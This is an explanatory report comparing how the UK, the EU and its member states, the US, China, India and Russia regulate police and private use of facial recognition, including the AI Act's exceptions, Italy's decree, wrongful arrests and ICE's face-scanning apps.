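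The groups want all these limits in the Act and warn that the safeguards would achieve much less if ministers picked only some. Responding to the Met's trial of handheld face searches, Big Brother Watch (2026) said on 20 November that the government's promises "increasingly ring hollow", and again called for a halt to new deployments. It said that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four such searches in South Wales but only 7 per cent of the population. The equality duty requires the police to find out why officers chose those people, which the figures don't show.

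The government had not published the Police Reform Bill by early December 2026. On 25 November, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into whether new police technology delivers its promised benefits and what controls would keep its use proportionate (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027, so the bill may reach Parliament before the committee reports.

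### Scotland

The Scottish Parliament makes the law on policing in Scotland, so a statute for forces in England and Wales would not settle what Police Scotland may do. The force does not use live facial recognition. The Scottish government intends to make sure police use is lawful before it begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). In England and Wales, the police began using the technology before the courts examined their rules.

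Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner and, since 2022, a statutory code of practice for police use of biometric data. The code doesn't cover everyone who operates a camera. In September, Liang (2026) reported in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that live facial recognition and AI video analysis had outgrown the country's 2011 framework for public cameras.

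The new British law could still apply to some cameras in Scotland. Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom* notes that the Home Office's consultation also covered matters that Westminster controls throughout the United Kingdom. Immigration is one of them, so the rules for Home Office cameras at a Scottish ferry port could come from London, while those for a police van outside came from Edinburgh.

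## The law in the European Union

British campaigners want Parliament to pass limits similar to those that already bind police in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Each member state decides whether its police may use the exceptions. The ban does not cover searches of recorded images, or cameras that a shop runs for its own purposes.

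### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the use of remote biometric identification systems only when they operate in real time, in publicly accessible spaces and for law enforcement.

"Real-time" means that the system captures a face, compares it and identifies the person without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so a police force can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before searching the video. The Act does not define how long a significant delay is. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. This is only guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means, as the Bundesnetzagentur points out.

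"Remote" excludes unlocking a phone with your face and passport gates. A "publicly accessible space" is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, whoever owns it and even if they have to buy a ticket. EDRi's examples include parks, libraries, shopping centres and sports venues. "Law enforcement" includes preventing crime as well as investigating it, and covers anyone acting on behalf of the police, so a police force can't avoid the ban by hiring a security company to run the cameras.

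### The three exceptions and their conditions

Police may use live facial recognition to look for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.

The third exception allows police to find or identify someone suspected of a serious crime. The crime must be one of 16 types listed in an annex to the Act, such as murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery and drug trafficking, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Raising the maximum sentence for shoplifting would not bring it under the exception, because shoplifting is not on the list. The Act therefore avoids the loophole that Big Brother Watch feared in a British law based on sentences alone.

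Police can rely on an exception only if their member state has passed a law that allows it, and a state may allow all, some or none of the exceptions. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The permission must limit the time, the area and the people the police may look for.

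In an emergency, officers can start scanning before they ask for permission, but they must ask within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They can also register the system after they start scanning, but they must complete the rights assessment beforehand.

### Two cameras in a shopping centre

Suppose police put a camera at the entrance to a shopping centre, with a watchlist of 9,000 wanted people, about as many as Manchester's watchlists hold. The software compares faces immediately, shoppers do nothing to take part, anybody can walk in, and the police are looking for offenders. The operation meets all four parts of the description, and no exception covers a general search for wanted people. Both arrests on Peterborough's first day were for missing court, which could not have justified live scanning under the Act.

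The police could limit the watchlist to suspects in murders and rapes. That would meet the requirement that the crimes be on the list, but they would still have to show why they needed to look for each suspect in this shopping centre.

Suppose a man has kidnapped a girl, police know who he is, and a witness has seen his car outside the centre. Police may look for the man because kidnapping is on the list, and for the girl because she is a victim covered by the first exception. If national law allows it, officers could load both faces and start searching at once, then ask a judge for permission within 24 hours.

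The second camera would scan as many innocent shoppers as the first but would probably lead to far fewer of them being stopped. With 50,000 shoppers, a list of 9,000 faces requires 450 million comparisons, and a list of two requires 100,000. At the worst-case rate of one mistake in 60 million comparisons, the long list would produce seven or eight false alerts, while the short list would have about a one in 600 chance of producing any.

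### Why a delay changes the rules

If the police record shoppers on Saturday and search the video on Monday, the AI Act's ban on "real-time" facial recognition does not apply. The Act classes retrospective searches as high-risk, which means they are legal but come with extra duties.

| | Live cameras | Recorded images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
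| Crimes that can justify a search for a suspect | 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Permission | Before each use; in an emergency, police must ask within 24 hours | Before the search or within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a suspect |
| Date the rules apply | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The duties for recorded images were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

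Critics say that the distinction leaves a gap. A protester whom the police can't lawfully identify during a march may be just as easy to identify from a recording two days later, and the consequences for her could be the same. The exemption for a first identification widens the gap, since identifying an unknown person is the most common reason to run such a search.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that detectives have long studied recordings after a crime. According to the Act's preamble, live scanning is more dangerous because officers act on the result immediately, with little chance to check or correct it. A retrospective search allows time to look for other evidence. The Act also forbids police to search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person, so they may not simply identify everyone at a march.

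This is a reasonable answer for an ordinary robbery investigation, but it relies on duties that do not yet apply. Until December 2027, the main European limit on these searches is the data protection directive for police, which allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards in national law. The protection this gives varies by country. In *AI Act all'italiana*, Franco Padella (2026) argues that the Digital Omnibus weakened the European guarantees just as Italy was adding exceptions.

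### Private operators and scraped faces

Article 5(1)(h) does not apply to a shopping centre that looks for customers it has banned, because the centre is not doing police work. The GDPR does apply, so the owner needs the customers' explicit consent or another exception for biometric data. Mercadona failed to meet this requirement, which also makes a private watchlist hard to justify in much of the EU. If the police gave the centre a list of suspects and asked it to look for them, the centre would be acting on their behalf and Article 5(1)(h) would apply.

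From December 2027, private systems that identify people at a distance will also count as high-risk. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people will have to confirm it separately. Countries can exempt the police from this rule, although police mistakes can lead to an arrest.

The ban on face scraping applies to both companies and public authorities. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. Clearview AI built its search engine this way. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines can be hard to collect, as Clearview's unpaid European fines show.

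The wording covers building a database, so it is arguable whether it also applies to a police force that only searches one. Italy's draft rules addressed this for live cameras by forbidding police to use any biometric database that contains indiscriminately scraped faces.

### Italy's draft decree

On 24 June 2026, the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI. The draft, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026), sets out different procedures for different uses.

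To prevent an attack or find a missing person, senior police officers would ask a public prosecutor for permission to use live cameras. The permission could last up to 15 days, and the prosecutor could renew it 15 days at a time, with no stated maximum. To find a suspect or a fugitive, the prosecutor would have to ask a judge.

Both procedures allowed officers to start before getting approval in an emergency. In a preventive operation, police would have 24 hours to ask the prosecutor for approval, and the prosecutor would have another 24 to decide. In a search for a suspect, the cameras could run for up to 72 hours before a judge ruled.

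Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, objects that police could begin a preventive operation after merely notifying the prosecutor, even orally. In his view, this makes judicial control practically impossible when people most need it. But the AI Act lets police start without permission in an emergency, so oral notice does not obviously breach it.

Giving the decision to a prosecutor is more questionable. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) notes that a judge usually grants this kind of permission elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure, because the prosecutor represents one side. In a 2021 case from Estonia, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. Italy can argue that its prosecutors are independent of the government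 and that a preventive operation may not involve a prosecution at all. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether such a prosecutor is a "judicial authority" under the AI Act.

Article 10, the most disputed part of the draft, was about recorded images. At a football match, for example, a camera at the gate would have measured each spectator's face and stored the result for seven days with the name and seat number from the ticket. If somebody threw a flare, police could compare a picture of the thrower with the stored faces. The stadium's owner could pay for the equipment, but would have to lend it to the police free of charge and give them exclusive control.

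Some critics argued that this broke the ban on face scraping, which also covers security camera footage. The government could reply that filming ticket holders at a gate is not scraping. Even so, the police would have held a searchable database of thousands of people who were not suspected of anything.

### The Commission's warning and the August changes

On 30 July, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was "a prohibited practice", according to Sanremonews' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026). His statement was broader than the law, because the Act allows live use in three circumstances, which Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) set out. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026), the Italian government replied that it would continue to respect European law, and a parliamentary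 committee postponed its vote on the draft.

The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August, after a week of argument between two of the governing parties. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) described the main changes as checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, a stronger role for the data protection authority and tighter limits on police use of AI.

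The double check was not entirely new, because the June draft already required a judge's approval in searches for suspects. The prosecutor still decides alone on preventive operations. The June draft also included deletion after seven days, which reports listed among the safeguards. According to Il Post, one new safeguard was that police must delete the database for a live search when the permission expires.

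The important change was to Article 10. Vinciguerra (2026) explains in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that police may still keep pictures of people in squares, at stadiums and on marches, but software may not process the faces biometrically until someone has committed a crime. Spectators' pictures are deleted after a week if there is no crime, but if there is one, the software may have to process many of their faces to find a match. Studio Cataldi's *IA* reports that the final decree still allows police to link the pictures to the names on entry tickets.

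### Where the Italian decree stands

The decree became law as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). A day later, McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, described the change as a deployment. Police could now ask for permission to scan, but the law's start date does not show that any camera was running. The June draft left minimum standards of accuracy and checks for bias to a later ministerial decree, and gave the interior minister three months to set detailed rules on storing faces at events. If the final text kept that deadline, those rules are due at the end of December.

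Police who scan without valid permission must delete what they collected, except for data they obtained lawfully "on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* (2026) reported that the text approved in August did not specify the other grounds. Italy's data protection authority had warned in July that such a vague exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards, and had asked for the law to define it. An officer who scanned a square unlawfully might use the exception to argue for keeping the video, even though the face matches had to be deleted.

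### Hungary's law on banned marches

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to ban gatherings that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to children. The measure targeted Budapest Pride, an annual LGBT march. People who attended a banned gathering risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them. The change also let police use the technology for every other petty offence.

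Live scanning of such a march would clearly break the AI Act, because attending it is not one of the 16 types of crime and does not carry a four-year sentence. But Hungarian police normally send a picture to a forensic institute, which compares it with official photographs. If this happened days after the march, the government could argue that the search was retrospective and outside the ban. Campaigners reply that the system can work quickly enough to count as real-time.

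The high-risk rules, delayed until December 2027, will require a retrospective search to be linked to a criminal offence. It is doubtful whether a petty offence under Hungarian law will be enough. Until the rules apply, opponents have to rely mainly on data protection and human rights law. They have a strong precedent in Glukhin v. Russia.

More than 100,000 people joined Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police later said they would not fine participants. The threat of identification evidently did not prevent a large turnout, but the count excludes people who stayed at home because of it. Someone who needs to hide their sexuality from an employer has more to fear from being identified than from the fine.

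### France and Germany

France has been more cautious about live cameras than about searching records. For the 2024 Olympics, it passed a law that let police test software for spotting abandoned bags, crowd surges and similar dangers but forbade facial recognition. French police have been able to use facial recognition to search photographs in a national criminal records file since 2012, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice in 2022.

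Germany's federal criminal police have searched stored photographs by face since 2008. The state of Hesse went further in July 2025, when its police began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station. State law allows them to search for missing people, victims of serious crimes and people who pose a terrorist threat, with a judge's approval. The police look for a few named people, so the system is more like a search for a kidnapper than a British operation with thousands of faces on its watchlist.

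Press reports in 2024, before the European ban took effect, said that police in Saxony, another German state, were using a system that compared the faces of people in passing cars with pictures of suspects after a few seconds. Under the AI Act's definition, such a short delay would almost certainly count as real-time use rather than recorded use.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's study

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) published a study of police use of facial recognition on 30 September 2026, the day Italy's decree took effect. FRA combined legal analysis with interviews of police and other experts, observations of officers at work and a public survey in selected member states. According to FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes*, the project examined particular police uses instead of judging the technology as a whole. This suits a law that treats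 a search for a missing child differently from a search for a shoplifter.

The agency found that police in a growing number of member states use or are considering remote biometric identification. It accepts that the technology can support public security and protect people from crime, but says the technology also poses serious risks to fundamental rights. It does not call for a complete ban, so its position is closer to that of the British groups that want legislation first than to EDRi's.

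FRA wants each country to have a comprehensive law before its police start using facial recognition. FRA says the law should define the purposes of use, limit the identification of people at peaceful assemblies and political gatherings, and provide for independent oversight and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights.

Italy's decree meets part of this test. It defines the purposes, and the June draft required a rights assessment before any live use. But it allows police to keep pictures of people on a march and search them by face after a crime, and a prosecutor, not a judge, approves preventive operations. Hungary's law fails the test more clearly, because it gave police the technology to identify people at a peaceful march.

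## The law in the United States, China, India and Russia

The United States has no national rules for police use of facial recognition, unlike the European Union, which has one set for its 27 members. What American police may do depends on the city, the state and the agency the officer works for. China has detailed national rules, but they restrict shops and housing managers much more than the police. India and Russia have built large police facial recognition systems without first passing a law about them.

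### Why the United States has no national law

States and cities run most American police forces. Congress has limited power to tell these forces how to investigate crimes, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives them. A group of Democrats proposed doing so in a 2020 bill that would also have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition. Neither that bill nor later versions passed.

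Congress could regulate companies directly, but it has not passed a general privacy law. Its members have disagreed for years about whether such a law should override stricter state laws, such as the Illinois biometrics act, and whether it should allow people to sue over violations.

Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) notes that federal law does not specifically address live facial recognition by police. The Supreme Court's Fourth Amendment rulings on phone location records may eventually limit this use, but the Court has not decided a case about face-scanning cameras. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain private companies.

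### City bans and state rules

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban did not cover shops or federal agencies. Oakland, Boston and several other cities passed similar bans. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, starting in January 2021. A customer whose face a Portland shop scans can sue for her losses or for $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is higher.

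Baltimore restricted the use of facial recognition by businesses and residents but exempted the police, whom the city did not control at the time. The ordinance expired at the end of 2022.

Other places have also loosened their rules. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later, it allowed them to use software that had scored at least 98 per cent in federal tests. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, then allowed it under certain conditions in 2022. San Francisco kept its ban, but the Washington Post found in 2024 that the city's police had asked other forces to run face searches for them at least five times.

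About 15 states had laws on police face searches by the start of 2025, and they differ mainly in who has to approve a search. Montana requires a warrant. Massachusetts requires a court order, but police only have to show that the search is relevant to an investigation, which is much easier than showing probable cause. Washington State normally requires a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking. Maryland forbids live identification and limits searches of recorded images to listed crimes, but doesn't require a judge's approval. Elsewhere, police departments mostly write their own rules.

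### Wrongful arrests

Maryland also forbids police to arrest someone solely because of a match. The rule responds to cases like that of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his wife and children in January 2020 and held for about 30 hours. Software had matched his driving-licence photograph to blurred footage of a man stealing watches. A security contractor who had seen only the footage had then picked Williams out of a set of photographs.

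Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to change its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone because of a facial recognition match, or because a witness picked that person out of a photo line-up based only on the match. Someone who resembles the suspect can mislead both the software and the witness.

By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. More have come to light since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. That July, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for a bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case after her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time.

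A dozen or so known cases are very few compared with the number of searches American police run, but nobody knows the true number of cases. Many states don't require police to tell defendants about a face search, so a wrongly accused person may never learn why officers suspected them.

### Private cameras in New Orleans

All of these arrests followed searches of recorded images. American police have mostly avoided live scanning. In New Orleans it began through a private charity, Project NOLA, which Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. The charity now has more than 5,000 cameras, which residents, bars and churches pay to host. About 200 of them can recognise faces, and these look for around 250 people on the charity's "hot lists".

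Some of those people are wanted by the authorities. Lagarde adds others himself because he believes they are involved in serious crime. He told the American public radio network NPR that the system produces hundreds of alerts on busy days. With only about 250 people listed, either the cameras are detecting many of the same people repeatedly or many of the alerts are wrong.

New Orleans' 2022 ordinance, which replaced its ban on facial recognition, allows police to search for a face after a violent crime. It requires two reviews of any match and forbids arrests based on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. The ordinance does not allow live surveillance, but officers still received live alerts from Project NOLA for about two years, until the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused them in April 2025. A proposal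 to legalise the alerts failed to advance, and its sponsor withdrew it that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

New Orleans police regained remote access to Project NOLA's cameras after a meeting in November 2025, though without the live alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Emails obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber show that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs that month so that he could find suspects. The police dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, arguing that asking someone else to search was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, presumes that the practice continued after November but acknowledges having no proof. In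 August 2026, Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described the network as still running.

Lagarde considers his system more accountable than a city-run one, because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. That gives a bar owner on Bourbon Street some control but gives none to the people walking past. They can't vote Lagarde out, and public records laws largely don't apply to his organisation. The law professor Ryan Calo worries that police could use such an arrangement to avoid the constitutional limits on their own surveillance.

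The American Civil Liberties Union's Louisiana branch says the idea of replacing Project NOLA's private network with a city-run one stalled partly because people feared that federal immigration officers would take over the city's network. Project NOLA already sends matches to federal agencies, according to Axios.

### Immigration officers in the street

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app returns a name, a date of birth and whether the person is under a deportation order. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

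ICE officers use an app for operator-initiated facial recognition, as British police do on their handsets, but the rules are very different. People cannot refuse a scan, and the Department of Homeland Security keeps the picture for 15 years, even if the person is an American citizen, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that has called on ICE to stop using the app. Officers cannot exempt citizens because they don't know who is a citizen until they have scanned the face. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman, has said that ICE told his committee an officer may trust a match over a birth certificate. British police are supposed to treat a match only as intelligence to check.

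ICE previously used facial recognition mainly at ports of entry and in child exploitation cases. By January 2026 it had used the Mobile Fortify app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit described in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Officers used the app in Minnesota during a campaign that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that ICE's use of facial recognition harms Black migrants most. Part of their evidence on accuracy comes from *Gender Shades*, which did not test face matching. Their argument about exposure is stronger, because officers choose whom to scan. If officers choose people by skin colour, even an app that made no errors would be used mostly on people of colour.

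The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June 2026 that his department had also used facial recognition on protesters and had identified people who attended protests in both Oregon and New Jersey. The administration denies keeping a database of protesters. People deciding whether to join a protest probably care more about whether an officer can look them up than about what the database is called.

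Local police are now getting the same power. In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) revealed an internal document about a second app, designed for officers who make immigration arrests on ICE's behalf under a scheme involving about 1,300 police agencies. According to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), the app compares a face with more than 250 million records, then displays either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. At the worst-case error rate in the British test, one in 60 million comparisons, a search that size would produce about four false matches, though ICE's software may be more or less accurate.

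It is unclear whether officers need any suspicion before using the second app. DHS says its methods are constitutional. Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026, and the government told the court it would ask it to dismiss the case. The case was still open in March, according to Mustafa (2026) in *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that a judge in Oregon has issued a preliminary injunction in a case about warrantless immigration arrests, in which evidence emerged that officers had used facial recognition.

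City bans on facial recognition don't apply to federal officers, because cities can't regulate them. A Portland pharmacy that scanned its customers could owe each of them $1,000 a day, but an ICE officer could scan the same people on the pavement outside without owing them anything.

### The Rite Aid order

The main federal case against a business also involved pharmacies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive practices even without a privacy law. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020.

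Rite Aid had built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing, often from poor-quality pictures. It did not test the accuracy of its facial recognition system before using it, and it told staff not to mention the system to customers. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops across the country. Staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC found that false alerts were more likely in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

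Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to delete the pictures and any software developed from them. The FTC objected to Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, not to the lack of consent as such, so another retailer could try to comply by testing its system properly and training its staff. The ban lasts until at least the end of 2028, but it has had little practical effect since Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025. The FTC has no similar power over the police.

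### China

China regulates businesses through a national law, the Personal Information Protection Law, which has been in force since November 2021. Under Article 26, anyone who installs cameras or identification equipment in a public place must need it for public security and put up clear signs. They may use the pictures for another purpose only with each person's separate consent. A shopping centre that installs cameras for security therefore can't lawfully use them to recognise its best customers unless those customers agree.

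The best-known Chinese case began before that law. Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a safari park in 2019 and agreed to enter by fingerprint. A few months later the park told pass holders that they would have to use facial recognition instead. Guo sued. In November 2020 a court ordered the park to pay him 1,038 yuan (then about $160) and delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprint data as well.

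Guo won mainly because the park had changed the terms of a contract. The courts didn't rule that scanning visitors' faces was unlawful, and they rejected his request to declare the park's entry rules invalid. But the case attracted a lot of attention, and in 2021 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets residents who object to facial recognition demand another way into their housing compound.

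China's rules specifically about facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for scanning faces, and must assess the risks first. It can't require people to prove who they are by facial recognition alone if another method would achieve the same purpose. A gym, for instance, would have to let members use a card. Organisations that rely on consent must let people withdraw it. Nobody may install facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets.

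The rules also require an organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 people to register with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days. Officials can then see who holds large collections of facial data, which helps them enforce the rules and locate the data. Developers who process faces only to research the technology or train algorithms are exempt.

These rules restrict the state much less than they restrict businesses such as gyms. The 2021 law applies to public bodies and bars them from exceeding their legal powers. But they don't need consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to inform people if doing so would impede that work. Cameras must serve public security, which stops a shopping centre from tracking its customers but hardly limits the police. Because public security is their job, the police can still scan a crowd for a protester or track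 Uighurs.

If a business breaks the law, the person it scanned can sue, and the business has to prove it was not at fault. If a public body misuses facial data, the usual remedy is for a higher authority to order it to stop. Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a lawsuit like Guo's would have little chance against the police.

### India

In July 2019, India's National Crime Records Bureau invited companies to build a facial recognition system that police forces across the country could use to find suspects and missing people and to identify bodies. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in New Delhi, asked what law authorised it. The bureau cited a 2009 cabinet decision and argued that the software merely automated the existing practice of comparing photographs.

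The foundation replied that a cabinet decision is not a law. This matters because India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. The argument resembles the one in Bridges, but South Wales Police had a published policy and general legislation to rely on.

India's parliament has since strengthened the government's position without settling the question. A 2022 law lets police take photographs and other measurements of people they arrest and keep the records for 75 years. This gives police a lawful source of pictures for a watchlist, but the law doesn't mention scanning people in the street. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 generally requires businesses to have consent or another listed ground for using personal data, but it exempts criminal investigations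 from most of its duties and lets the central government exempt whole agencies. The main duties for businesses are due to apply from May 2027.

The leading challenge to police use comes from Hyderabad, where officers stopped the activist S. Q. Masood in the street in May 2021, told him to take off his mask and photographed him. Masood feared they would add the picture to a facial recognition database, and got no answer when he asked what law allowed it. He petitioned the Telangana High Court, which asked the state to respond in January 2022 but had not decided the case more than two years later. Police in Telangana could keep using the technology in the meantime.

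### Russia

Moscow has one of the largest face-scanning networks outside China, with more than 200,000 cameras in streets, courtyards and metro stations. Russian law requires written consent before anyone processes biometric data, except for police investigations, defence and security. When the activist Alyona Popova challenged the cameras in 2019, Moscow courts relied on a different argument, that the city had not processed her biometric data, because it had only filmed her and had not established her identity.

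Police use the cameras to find people who have protested and people they expect to protest. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and concluded that facial recognition had played an important role in the arrest of hundreds of protesters. On some public holidays, officers detained known activists at metro barriers before any demonstration had begun, because the cameras had flagged their faces as being on a list.

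After Russia began conscripting men for the war in Ukraine in September 2022, police detained men in the Moscow metro and handed them draft papers. In spring 2023 the city's military commissioner said that officials would use the video surveillance system to find people avoiding the draft. This is a case of function creep, because Moscow had promoted its cameras as a way to catch criminals and find missing people.

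Russia has been much stricter with businesses. A law passed in December 2022 moved most commercial biometric identification onto a state-controlled system and barred companies from refusing service to people who won't provide biometric data. Passengers on the Moscow metro can insist on paying by card instead of by facial recognition, but they can't reach the platform without passing the police cameras.

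### Who is restrained and what a scanned person can do

| | Whom the rules restrain most | Whether consent counts | Who authorises police use | Remedy for a person who was scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Varies: businesses in Illinois, both police and businesses in Portland | For businesses in some places; not for police | Usually the agency itself; a judge in some states | Damages from businesses in some places; a constitutional claim against police |
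| China | Businesses and housing managers | Often for businesses; not for police | The police and other authorities | A lawsuit against a business; a complaint about a public body |
| India | Businesses, mainly from 2027 | Usually for businesses; not for police | The police | A petition to a High Court |
| Russia | Businesses | For businesses; not for police | The police and city authorities | Little in practice against the state |

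In all four countries, consent requirements restrict only businesses. Exempting the police is sensible, since a wanted man would never agree to a scan, but they then need some other restraint, such as a judge's approval or a narrow list of crimes. Only some American states and cities provide one. A government can give customers real rights against a gym or a bank and still keep all its own power to watch them, as China and Russia have done. It may even gain power, as when Russia moved companies' biometric data into a state-controlled system.

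Legal remedies in the United States are weaker in practice than in law. The Supreme Court has made it very difficult to win damages from federal officers who violate the Constitution, so someone whom ICE wrongly scanned may have to rely on a state or a campaign group to seek an injunction. Russians lost their main outside remedy when Russia left the European human rights system in September 2022, and nobody can bring a case like Glukhin's over events after that date.

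People also need to know that the police scanned them before they can use any remedy. Glukhin could not prove that he had been scanned, Masood could not find out what had happened to his picture, and New Orleans police did not tell the people they arrested that live facial recognition had played a part. Maryland requires prosecutors to tell defendants about a face search, a requirement that is easy to meet and does not stop police from looking for anyone. But the rule helps only defendants, and the great majority of people whom cameras scan never hear from the police.
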